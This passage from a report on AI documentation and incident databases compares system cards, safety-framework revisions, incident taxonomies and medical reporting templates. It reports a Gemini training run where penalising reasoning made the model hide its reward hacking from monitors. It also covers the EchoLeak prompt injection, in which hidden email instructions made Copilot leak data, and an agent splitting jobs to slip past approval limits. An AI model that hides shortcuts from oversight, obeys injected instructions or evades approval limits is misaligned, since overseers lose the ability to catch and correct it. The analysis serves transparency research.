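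In this report's terms, STREAM is mostly prompted narrative. A few criteria need only a number, but most need a sentence or two. McCaslin and colleagues wanted a standard that developers could meet only by giving useful information, so they preferred specific questions such as "Does it describe the domain experience of the question-writers?" to vague ones such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?" A developer could answer the vague question with "experts developed the test through a rigorous process", but would have to name a qualification to answer the specific one.

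Some details could help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. STREAM lets a developer withhold them without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. In a sample question, the developer can black out the pathogen's name and leave enough text to show how hard the task is. The public has to trust the outside body, but that is better than an unexplained omission.

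STREAM measures only reporting. A developer could describe a badly designed test in full and get a perfect score, so the standard can't show whether a model is safe. It also counts only what appears in the system card, so a developer that doesn't repeat the human expert scores from a benchmark's original paper gets no credit for them.

### Three reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. All three models are now several generations old, so the results describe reporting practice at that time.

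Two of the three researchers graded most of the tests independently and wrote down their reasons. Only one did so for Gemini at first. All three then discussed every judgement, settled most disagreements by consensus and voted on a few. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant but may have been more inclined than outsiders to think each one matters.

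STREAM has separate criteria for human-graded and model-graded tests, and for tests with and without a human baseline, so fewer than 28 criteria apply to any one test. The table shows how many of the applicable criteria each report at least partly met.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures), open-ended version | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
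| Claude 4 | Subset of LAB-Bench (biology research), its best result | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and a weapons-knowledge test, its joint best | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so a typical report from spring 2025 would probably have done worse.

The researchers also took the best score among the three reports on each criterion. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met. Secrecy and difficulty therefore don't explain many of the gaps, since a competitor had published the same kind of detail. For example, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology scores, and only the other two companies gave human scores for the same test.

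Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models and included no human scores. This showed improvement but gave little idea of how capable the new model was. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini did better than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They point out that the virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

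No report met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues draw attention to three of them:

- **Sample questions.** Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing one, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.
- **Full details of elicitation.** The companies gave some basic information, but not enough to judge whether better prompts or tools would have raised the scores.
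- **Conditions that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic gave a threshold for each benchmark, but didn't explain which combination of results would have led it to rate the model as more dangerous.

Companies may have made some of these omissions because published questions can leak into the training data of later models, and because details of elicitation may be commercially valuable or help an attacker. But publishing one partly redacted question carries little risk, and OpenAI had already published redacted questions in an earlier study.

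Nobody appears to have published a STREAM assessment of a 2026 system card. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, and the 2026 cards are long. But nobody has systematically measured whether the extra pages include a sample question or a full account of elicitation.

### One virology test, two answer formats

The Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures whether a model can identify what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. In the o3 report, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks the one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, so a reader would reasonably conclude that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at this kind of work.

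SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must pick out every correct answer. A question with five options has five possible responses if the model chooses one, but 31 if it can choose any combination, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time instead of 20%. Eliminating a few bad options also helps much less. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

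| Version of the test | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| Pick every correct answer (SecureBio's recommendation) | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have been so close to the maximum that it could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. OpenAI also used an early variant with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

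OpenAI stated the format it used, so a field for "answer format" would have been filled in correctly without alerting anyone to a problem. The useful field is the one on departures from the designers' recommended method, which STREAM requires for full credit. For o3, it might have read "We asked for one correct answer; the designers recommend asking for all of them, which is harder." Readers would then have known not to take the two scores of 59% at face value.

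This field wouldn't have worked perfectly in April 2025, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out. OpenAI would have had to ask SecureBio or update the report later. OpenAI was clearly willing to explain such choices, since it described in the same report how it changed another benchmark, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. A field would have prompted it to explain its choice for the virology test too.

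By 2026, SecureBio was publishing some of these details itself. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI's filters for hazardous biology questions were off during the tests. In another assessment, SecureBio describes its answer formats and corrects scores for refusals, because two comparison models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some tests. Without that correction, refusals can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Under STREAM's rules, a developer would get credit for such details only if it repeated them in its own system card.

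### A training accident that no form asks about

A reporting standard, like the form in the clinic example, has no field for events its designers didn't foresee. In October 2026, Google described an accident in which a penalty for taking shortcuts affected a model's written reasoning during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

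Developers often train a model by rewarding good answers. Sometimes the model earns the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding model might write a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes mention the shortcut there, which gives a human or an automated monitor a chance to catch it. If training penalises these mentions, the model may learn to take the shortcut without writing about it.

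Google found evidence of this in an existing small training run, according to a passage from the Argon report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

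A developer watching only the model's written reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The finding is therefore useful to anyone who monitors a model this way, but it would be hard to fit into a standard field. STREAM has no field for it, because it covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Even a specific field such as "Did you penalise this model's written reasoning?" could have missed it, since the run was not part of any production model. Google could have truthfully answered "no" for Argon without disclosing the accident.

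Google risked little by describing the accident, because the model never reached the public and the result supported its existing policy. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar accidents have gone unreported. The passage is in subsection 3.4.5.2, more than 90 pages into the report, where a hurried reader could easily miss it. An open prompt such as "Describe any training errors that could affect monitoring, including errors in other models" would give such accounts a regular place without limiting what the developer can write.

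### Information in many places

Readers often need more than one document to get a complete description of a model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, describes the model's safety measures as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. This avoids repetition, but readers have to consult all three documents and work out which measures differ.

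The *AI Transparency Atlas* reviewed documents for five frontier models of late 2025 and found that each company stressed different things. Meta's material on Llama 4 emphasised energy use and the model's environmental footprint, for example, while Anthropic's on Claude 4.5 included sections on the model's possible welfare. The *Atlas* also found 947 different section names in the cards it collected. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight.

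The researchers rated 11 categories of content in their 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. About 65% of the cards had something on safety evaluation and about 60% had something on bias, but much of it was superficial. Only about 20% had anything on interpretability, or how a model reaches its outputs. Out-of-scope uses appeared in about 60%, so the researchers' summary that safety categories often fall below half looks too strong. The ratings are better evidence that the cards lack detail than that they omit these topics entirely.

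The team also built a program to score 50 models against a list of documentation items based on EU rules and an existing academic index. For each item, the program searches the web for relevant documents, and three language models vote on a rating from the same scale. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Safety items carry the most weight, with deception, hallucinations and child safety worth four points each. Out of a possible 200 points per item, the 50 models together lost 148 on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety.

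These scores depend on what the search finds and how the language models judge it, and at least one result looks odd. xAI scored about 80%, among the best providers, on documents from late 2025 or earlier. Yet Campsie and colleagues write that Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with any kind of extensive model card. The program may have combined information from several sources, or the language models may have scored it too leniently. Either way, a high completeness score doesn't mean that a reader can find the information in one place.

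One proposal is that every important model's documentation include a core of 20 to 30 fields in a format that programs can read. This would help with naming, since a program could find "intended use" without knowing 97 alternative names for it. It would help less with scores, which also depend on the test settings. *Evaluation Cards* addresses this by recording the settings along with more than 100,000 published results.

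### Changes that the developer doesn't announce

A system card also depends on the developer's safety framework, a published policy that sets out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. When Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 does not reach the company's "CB-2" threshold for help with new biological or chemical weapons, readers need to know whether the threshold or the tests have changed since the last card.

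Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' safety frameworks and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. He checked whether each company's own account of a revision mentioned the changes to its commitments. Companies had published accounts for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 such changes. For 252 of these changes (64%), the account didn't tell readers that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction. This standard is strict, because it counts a change as silent even if the company mentioned the general topic. The accounts didn't touch on 118 of the changes (30%) at all.

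Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and to check it, and made the final decisions himself. No other person coded the changes independently. In one check, two other Claude models coded a sample of the changes. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about partial announcements, so the lenient figure is probably more reliable than the strict one. Another limitation is that Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

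Three of the study's eight accounts were narratives, such as blog posts, and five were itemised lists of changes. On the strict standard, 70% of changes were silent in the narratives and 61% in the lists, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few documents. Zhu found that the share of silent changes was more strongly related to the number of items a company listed than to the length of its account. He gives the example of Microsoft, which listed six items for 21 changes and left 86% silent, and OpenAI, which listed 12 for 42 changes and left 57% silent. But both companies listed one item for every 3.5 changes, so what they put in each item must have mattered too.

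Companies were less open about changes that loosened their commitments. Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where the company had published an account, 70% of these changes were silent on the strict standard, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. For instance, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly through the example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress in AI research. The new version refers only to "historical rates", with no number, yet the announcement described the company's thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu doesn't claim that anyone meant to hide these changes, and people who write announcements may just be keener to describe additions.

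A redline marks every difference between two versions, so it leaves less to the writer's judgement than a written summary does. Anthropic has published redlines for five of the seven revisions of its main framework that Zhu lists. It has not published one for the largest revision, in which 58 of 86 material changes counted as silent under the strict standard. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's written summaries left out two. A redline doesn't show which edits matter, so readers still have to pick out the ones that alter a commitment.

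## How well do AI incident databases record causes and harms?

Unlike system cards, which developers write about their own products, AI incident databases depend mostly on outsiders, usually journalists. These outsiders can describe a harm in detail but rarely get to examine the system that caused it.

### One entry, from news story to database

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a patient who had let an AI scribe transcribe her appointment with a urologist. The scribe, a program that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes, falsely recorded that she was taking illegal drugs. By September, the AI Incident Database listed the story as Incident 1695 on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*.

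Anyone can submit an article. Most of the submission form's nine fields describe the article rather than the event: its web address, headline, author, dates and full text. In their guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to paraphrase the article or tidy its wording.

An editor then decides whether the event belongs in the database, mainly by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. In the scribe case, it clearly would not have. If the urologist had deleted the false line before anyone relied on it, editors would normally have classed the event as a product error and left it out.

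Next, the editor checks whether the event is already in the database. A second article about the same appointment would be added to Incident 1695 as another report. A similar error about a different patient could be a "variant", which is a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. But if nobody knows which scribe one of the clinics used, Atherton and McGregor prefer to link the two events only as "related". So if a journalist leaves out a product's name, the database can fail to show that the same product has failed twice.

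The editor also writes the database's record of the incident. The ABC's headline was "Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated". The database's title specifies the false claim, about psychedelic mushrooms, and adds "reportedly" because editors record allegations without ruling on them. The incident date should be the day of the event. If no source gives that day, the editor uses the first available date from an ordered list of substitutes, ending with the article's publication date, so the same field can hold different kinds of date.

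Editors can name a developer only if a source does. Atherton and McGregor cite a bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated errors. They warn editors not to guess who developed the AI tool in such a case from the law firm's list of clients. If no source names the developer, editors can enter a broader class, such as "generative AI developers", or leave the field blank.

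Editors also avoid routine "Unknown" tags, which add little information and distort the database's counts. This makes the lists tidier but removes a useful signal like the one in the clinic example, where "Unknown" showed readers that something was missing. A blank in this database could mean that no source had the answer, that the editor didn't look for it, or that the entry is older than the field. For instance, the field for implicated systems is empty in some old entries, and editors don't have to fill it in when they change something else.

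Incidents are coded for harm and cause last, if at all. Outside groups contribute the taxonomies and are responsible for them, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*. An incident can stay in the database for years with a title, a date and a paragraph of description but without those codes.

### The fields in other databases

In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC's repository as of September 2024. They listed 26 fields that an incident database should publish. By their count, the AI Incident Database had 7 of them, AIAAIC had 18, and 6 were in neither.

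| Field | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and deployer | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of the incident | Yes | No |
| Affected parties | Yes | No |
| Location and sector | No | Yes |
| Technology and purpose of the system | No | Yes |
| Physical, environmental and economic harm | No | Yes, for paying members |
| Psychological, property and human rights harm | No | No |
| System version, severity and cause | No | No |

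This comparison slightly understates what both databases record. AIAAIC has a field for a description and links, which could serve as a summary. The AI Incident Database now has a field for implicated systems, where editors can name a product or model, and its taxonomies cover location, sector and type of harm for incidents that someone has coded. But the last row is still accurate for the standard record in the AI Incident Database, which has no separate field for version, severity or cause.

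The OECD's monitor finds incidents by following news coverage, and in 2024 it did not accept submissions from the public. It is much larger than the AI Incident Database, with more than 16,600 entries in July 2026 compared with more than 1,500, according to *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated), a paper on AI security incidents. Its size doesn't give it better information about causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that both databases draw on news articles, and that neither collects activity logs, system details or information about the tools an AI agent used.

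The databases also differ in what they include. AIAAIC lists smog from the gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI. Agarwal and Nene argue that this is not an AI incident, because no AI application produced the smog. The AI Incident Database would probably leave it out, since its editors exclude events that involve an AI company but not an AI system. Adding up environmental harm across the two databases would therefore mix two definitions of an AI incident.

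### Coding the harm and coding the cause

The AI Incident Database has two long-standing taxonomies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, designed one to classify harm. The other, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), classifies technical causes.

CSET counts something as AI harm only if it has four elements: an entity, a harm event or issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between that event or issue and the system's behaviour. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, seven of the 15 coded incidents in health and social work met this definition, compared with 21 of the 28 in transport and storage.

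CSET also separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, such as a violation of civil rights. The false line in the patient's notes would have caused tangible harm if, for example, it cost her money, but her distress would be harder to classify.

Annotators can enter "maybe" or "unclear", mark a date or a number of injuries as estimated, and explain themselves in a notes field. But some rules hide information. Under the field definitions on the AI Incident Database website, a lost limb and a scraped elbow each count as one injury. Another field records what kind of data went into the system, such as text or video. If the news report doesn't include this, annotators should enter whatever kind probably contributed to the harm, so readers can't tell a guess from a reported fact unless the annotator adds a note.

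GMF annotations mark guesses more consistently. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) describe the process in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. An annotator first identifies the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from news reports. The annotator then checks which methods systems with the same goal used in earlier incidents, and combines this with expert knowledge to suggest a method and a technical failure. Each label is either "known" or "potential", and includes the supporting passage and a comment explaining the choice.

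In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential". Each incident had an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes. Causes are probably the most numerous because an outsider can often think of several explanations and rule out none of them. Because annotators consult the labels on earlier incidents, a plausible but wrong guess about one translation system could influence the guesses about the next.

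| | CSET | GMF |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Who or what did the AI system harm, and how? | What technical failure led to the harm? |
| Form of the answers | Mostly fixed choices, with some free text and notes | Open list of labels, each with a supporting passage |
| How annotators show doubt | "Maybe", "unclear", marks for estimates | "Known" or "potential" on every label |
| Incidents coded by 2024 | 214 | 188 |

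The last row comes from *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who are editors and taxonomy designers. The database had over 750 incidents at the time, so fewer than three in ten had CSET codes and about a quarter had GMF codes. It has roughly doubled since then. Sidhu and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that nobody had applied any of its taxonomies to the whole database.

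GMF can't usefully cover every incident because it records technical failures. A deepfake used in a scam may come from a program that worked as its developer intended. The cause is then a person's decision, and GMF has no good place to record it.

The MIT AI Risk Repository has tried to get around the shortage of annotators by using a language model. The model reads the AI Incident Database's raw reports, rates the severity of each incident in ten categories of harm and lists possible causes (*Incident view*). It covers far more incidents than human annotators have, but relies on the same news stories.

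### How far coders agree

Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, then other people review the results. This should produce good data on how often annotators agree, but Paeth and colleagues give no figure. They report that better definitions, more examples and questions about the setting of an incident reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it. They attribute part of the remaining variation to annotators' different cultural and personal backgrounds.

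Intangible harm is especially difficult to record. An annotator reading about a biased recommendation system may be unable to tell whether it harmed anyone or only could have.

Bieringer and colleagues report a figure for agreement between coders, from a small pilot of a taxonomy for AI security incidents. Two of the researchers first coded 16 incidents and revised the questions. Three then used the revised questions to code five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels the coders shared by the number of different labels they used in total.

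Suppose Ana and Ben each give an incident six labels. Five are the same, but Ana adds "financial harm" and Ben adds "reputational harm". Together they used seven different labels and agreed on five, so the index is 5/7, or about 0.71. If each had given seven labels and they still agreed on five, they would have used nine different labels, and the index would be 5/9, or about 0.56.

In the pilot, the index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 across the five incidents, with a mean of 0.71. ChatGPT agreed less with the human coders, at around 0.55. So Ana and Ben's first attempt is about as good as the average between people, and their second is close to ChatGPT's result.

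Bieringer and colleagues call 0.71 good agreement. It is encouraging for a first test, but roughly two in seven labels still depended on who did the coding. The three coders had helped design the taxonomy, so coders who hadn't might well agree less. Unlike Cohen's kappa, the index doesn't correct for chance agreement, so the 0.71 isn't comparable with the 0.79 that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues reported for sorting model cards.

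The coders disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. Clearer instructions would probably help with this. They also disagreed about whether an incident could happen to other AI systems. No standard method exists for deciding this, and the coders may not have had enough information.

High agreement wouldn't show that the codes were right, either. Two people who read the same article and share the same assumptions about chatbots can easily pick the same wrong cause.

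### Events with no clear edges

Some incidents are hard to code because it isn't clear where they begin and end. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. The harm went on long after the accusations, because many children ended up in foster care. The editors recorded the scandal as one incident, though they could have recorded a separate incident for every family. A count of incidents therefore gives it the same weight as a single false line in a patient's notes.

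Repeated failures cause a similar problem. A popular chatbot that gives dangerous advice in a tiny fraction of conversations may still affect thousands of people, but a journalist will probably write about only one or two of them. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates, because nobody knows how many uses went well. They also expect English-language stories, wealthy countries and famous companies to be overrepresented.

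Some harm is visible only in aggregate. One entry is about a study that found YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It's unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, but Paeth and colleagues argue that the effect on society may be serious. The form's field for harmed parties works badly for harm to a group as large as an electorate, though it works well for an individual such as a patient.

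Severity scales can blur these differences further. An earlier version of CSET's taxonomy had a single field for overall severity. The AI Incident Database lists 46 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate and six as severe, with 16 unclear. The definition of "severe" covered both people who were gravely injured or killed and people who almost were, so a death and a near miss could get the same code, even though readers could easily tell them apart from the narrative.

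### Missing from the form or missing from the source

A database can lack a fact for two reasons. Sometimes the news report contains the fact, but the database has no field for it or nobody has filled the field in. A better form or more annotators would fix that. In other cases the reporter never knew the fact, so a new field would stay empty.

CSET's taxonomy includes a field for the AI tools and methods involved in an incident, such as neural networks or decision trees, although its designers didn't expect news reports to provide this information. According to the instructions, the annotator probably won't have enough information to complete the field and should then enter "unclear".

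| Missing information | Field in the AI Incident Database? | Who is likely to know? | Would a better form help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Not a separate one | The developer, sometimes the deployer | Sometimes, if it prompts someone to ask |
| Activity logs | No | The developer or deployer, until they delete them | Not without access to the logs |
| Tools available to an agent | No | The developer, deployer or user | Sometimes |
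| Severity | Only in coded incidents | Often the journalist | Yes, if someone does the coding |
| Root cause | Only in coded incidents | Often nobody until an investigation | Rarely |

Atherton and McGregor point out that, without knowing a system's version, researchers can't assume that the one named in a 2022 incident is the same as one with that name in 2026. Journalists could sometimes find the version if they knew to ask for it. The other technical gaps are harder for outsiders to fill.

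Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers found that an attacker could hide instructions in an email and make Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The public advisories describe the attack but don't explain why Copilot complied. It may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and complied anyway.

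These explanations could require different fixes. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the email, the prompts passed between Copilot's components, the model's written reasoning and a record of what Microsoft changed. Someone filling in a "root cause" box on a form might write only "prompt injection", the general name for this type of attack.

Coarse categories can also make different failures look alike. Ezell and colleagues give an example, taken from Paeth and colleagues, of two accidents involving the same model of self-driving car and similar injuries. One car braked unexpectedly, and the other misread a stop sign. A taxonomy might file both as collisions with physical injury, caused by conditions that differed from the training data. An engineer would need to know about the braking and the sign, details that the news reports may well contain but the coding leaves out.

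Paeth and colleagues distinguish between information that is unavailable to the person writing the report and information that nobody can obtain any more. Information of the first kind can become the second kind when a company deletes its logs. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic normally kept its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. If a newspaper found out about an incident two months later, the logs might already be gone. Longer storage would help investigators but would also keep more of users' private conversations.

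Even complete logs may not be enough to establish what caused the harm. Calling an AI system the cause requires judging what would have happened without it, which no record contains. GMF's "potential" label at least shows readers that the cause is a judgement.

Most of the worst gaps are therefore in the sources. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends a standard classification system, mandatory reports from companies, and an agency that investigates incidents. The classification system would make existing information easier to compare, while an investigator with access to the company's records could add information that no journalist has.

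### One set of fields for every database

The main argument for a standard schema, or common set of fields, is that it would make incidents easier to compare. A researcher who wants to know whether one product has caused similar harm in several countries currently has to match records that use different fields and definitions. Agarwal and Nene propose that every database publish the same 26 fields, including version, severity, cause and eight types of harm. Four more fields, containing the submitter's details, would stay private.

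A common form could also prompt people to report facts they would otherwise leave out. This benefit is much smaller for databases built from news stories, because the journalist has usually finished the article before anyone fills in the form.

Longer forms are harder to complete. Early reviewers of the taxonomy by Bieringer and colleagues called it bureaucratic because it asked for facts that the reporter wouldn't know or that a company wouldn't want to share. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that reporters fill in only some of the fields where necessary, and ideally import the system's details from its model card. That would save time when the card is good, but most model cards omit much of what an investigator would need. The European standards body ETSI nevertheless selected the taxonomy in late 2025 as the basis for a standard on sharing security information.

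A more basic objection is that annotators can misfile new kinds of failure when the categories are fixed. Agarwal and Nene also offer a taxonomy for telecoms, energy and other digital infrastructure, with four causes of failure: misconfigured AI, errors in predicting maintenance, security vulnerabilities, and human error in designing or overseeing the system. Suppose an agent running a telephone network got past an approval limit by splitting a large job into small ones, as the clinic's booking agent did. An annotator would probably choose human error, since somebody designed the limit badly. The incident would then be counted with ordinary oversights, and nobody searching by category would discover that agents had started splitting jobs to get past approval limits.

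Designers can add a category once they notice the pattern, but frequent changes make old and new figures hard to compare. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with how to make categories cover every incident while keeping them specific enough to be informative. They worry less about having several taxonomies, since CSET and GMF are used to answer different questions, than about conflicting definitions of an incident, which can determine whether a company has to report at all.

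GMF's open list of labels lets annotators add a label when they encounter a new kind of failure. The AI Incident Database similarly expands its vocabulary for systems, which now includes "AI agent systems" and "AI coding assistants". Both approaches make trends harder to interpret. If incidents involving agents rise sharply in 2027, some of the increase may come from editors using the new label, while similar incidents from earlier years remain under "chatbots" until someone recodes them.

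## Which format captures more when the two are tested side by side?

No published study appears to have randomly assigned AI developers or AI incident reporters to use either structured fields or free text and then compared what they wrote. The few AI studies that come close don't isolate the effect of the format. Medical researchers, however, have been testing report templates for years.

### The closest experiments in AI

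In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) gave 16 data scientists some code and an incomplete model card that contradicted the code in three places. The participants had about 20 minutes to choose one of two models and improve its card, then another 20 to build a new model and update the card. Eight, chosen at random, used DocML, a tool that explains each standard heading, links to good examples and warns about empty sections. The other eight knew about model cards but had no tool.

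Three of the eight people who used DocML wrote about ethics, and two of them noted that the model used race and ethnicity. Nobody in the other group mentioned ethics. These numbers are tiny, though. If three of the 16 people were going to write about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that all three would end up in the DocML group. The tool didn't make the cards more accurate. Each group had 24 contradictions to find (three per person), and the DocML group fixed nine while the other group fixed ten. Both groups wrote prose, so the experiment compares prompts with no prompts rather than fields with free text.

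*RiskRAG* (2025) tested readers instead of writers. Fifty AI developers compared the risk sections of existing model cards with computer-generated risk reports and rated the generated reports higher on every measure. The two versions differed in content as well as format, so the result doesn't show which format would lead a developer to disclose more.

Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use early versions of their FLARE-AI form to report real flaws they had already found. The researchers pointed out problems such as missing "unknown" options, but didn't report the same flaws in another format for comparison. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effect on reporting rates to future research. Their survey of existing forms shows that the number of fields is a poor guide to how much a form covers. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields and covers 11 kinds of information, while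 the longest form has 53 fields and covers 19. A single text box can cover several kinds of information, although reporters may not supply them all.

### Ultrasound scans and X-rays

A trial of ultrasound reports found the largest advantage for structured fields. In *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck sonographies*, Weimer, Künzel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 128 doctors, nearly all of them trainees, on a German training course to write free text or use a structured template. Each doctor received two of ten cases, with a patient history and ultrasound images. Two specialists scored the reports against model reports by experts.

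| Measure | Free text (118 reports) | Structured template (138 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 20.5% | 72.4% |
| Accuracy | 12.5% | 77.3% |

The accuracy score is the share of the available points that a report earned for correct details, so leaving out a detail lowered it just as an error did. The free-text score of 12.5% therefore doesn't mean that most of what the doctors wrote was wrong. Many of the points were for normal findings. A doctor who correctly described a blocked salivary duct but didn't mention the healthy structures around it would have lost points for each of them. Weimer and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring may favour the template.

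Normal findings matter in medicine because a surgeon can tell from them that someone has looked. In this trial, however, the images didn't show every structure, and the doctors were supposed to report the ones they couldn't see as unremarkable. Doctors could therefore earn some of the points by calling a structure normal without having examined it, which a template makes very easy to do.

A study of dental X-rays also found that narratives omitted a lot, but the omissions rarely seemed to matter for treatment. Schnitzer, Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Structured reporting enhances diagnostic quality in periapical dental radiographs*, took 50 narrative reports that three dentists had written in their ordinary work. Another dentist used a template to write a structured report on each of the same X-rays. Two more dentists assessed all 100 reports. They found key information missing in 91%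 of their assessments of narratives and 4% of those of structured reports. The narratives often left out fillings and other restorations, bone loss and the state of the gums. Yet the assessors considered the information sufficient for a treatment decision in 98% of assessments of narratives and 99% of those of structured reports.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the narratives. Dentists wrote them for everyday use, while the structured reports were produced for a study, and the person who designed the template also developed the questionnaire. The treatment question was too easy to show a difference between the formats, since both scored almost 100%. The template did make the reports easier to assess consistently. Agreement between the two assessors, corrected for chance, was 0.95 for structured reports and 0.38 for narratives.

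Templates may have little effect on whether a doctor reaches the right diagnosis. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), readers reported on chest X-rays in free text and in structured form, and their diagnostic accuracy was no different. The structured form did change where they looked, with less experienced readers spending more of their attention on the X-ray and less on the report. So researchers found a very large advantage for structure when they counted items on a list, but little or none when they looked at treatment decisions or diagnoses.

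Structure may also save time. In *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Structured Reporting Web Tool* (Karim, Fegeler and colleagues, 2013), four radiologists reported on 16 patients with a bulge in the main abdominal artery. They were faster with the structured tool, but they always used it second, at least a week after reporting on the same patients in free text, so familiarity with the cases may have helped. The tool still included free-text boxes so that radiologists could describe unusual findings.

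### A stroke registry that uses both formats

The German Stroke Registry collects structured fields and free text about the same patients, all of whom had a procedure to reopen a large blocked artery in the brain. Clinicians record complications at four points, from the procedure to 90 days later, using fields for common complications and a free-text box for anything the fields don't cover.

In *Decoding Complications*, Asperger, Weller and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 18,069 patients at 30 centres. They used a language model to sort the free text into categories, and its labels closely matched those that two doctors had agreed on for a test sample. They counted each complication once per patient at each point in time and, excluding deaths, found 16,359. Of these, 54.3% appeared only in free text, 41.2% only in fields and 4.5% in both.

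Free text captures more complications overall, but the result is very different when complications that had a matching template field are counted separately from those that had none.

| Type of complication | Only in fields | In both | Only in free text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight types that both formats could record | 6,135 | 732 | 1,345 | 8,212 |
| Types with no field | 0 | 0 | 7,546 | 7,546 |
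| Types found only in fields | 601 | 0 | 0 | 601 |
| All | 6,736 | 732 | 8,891 | 16,359 |

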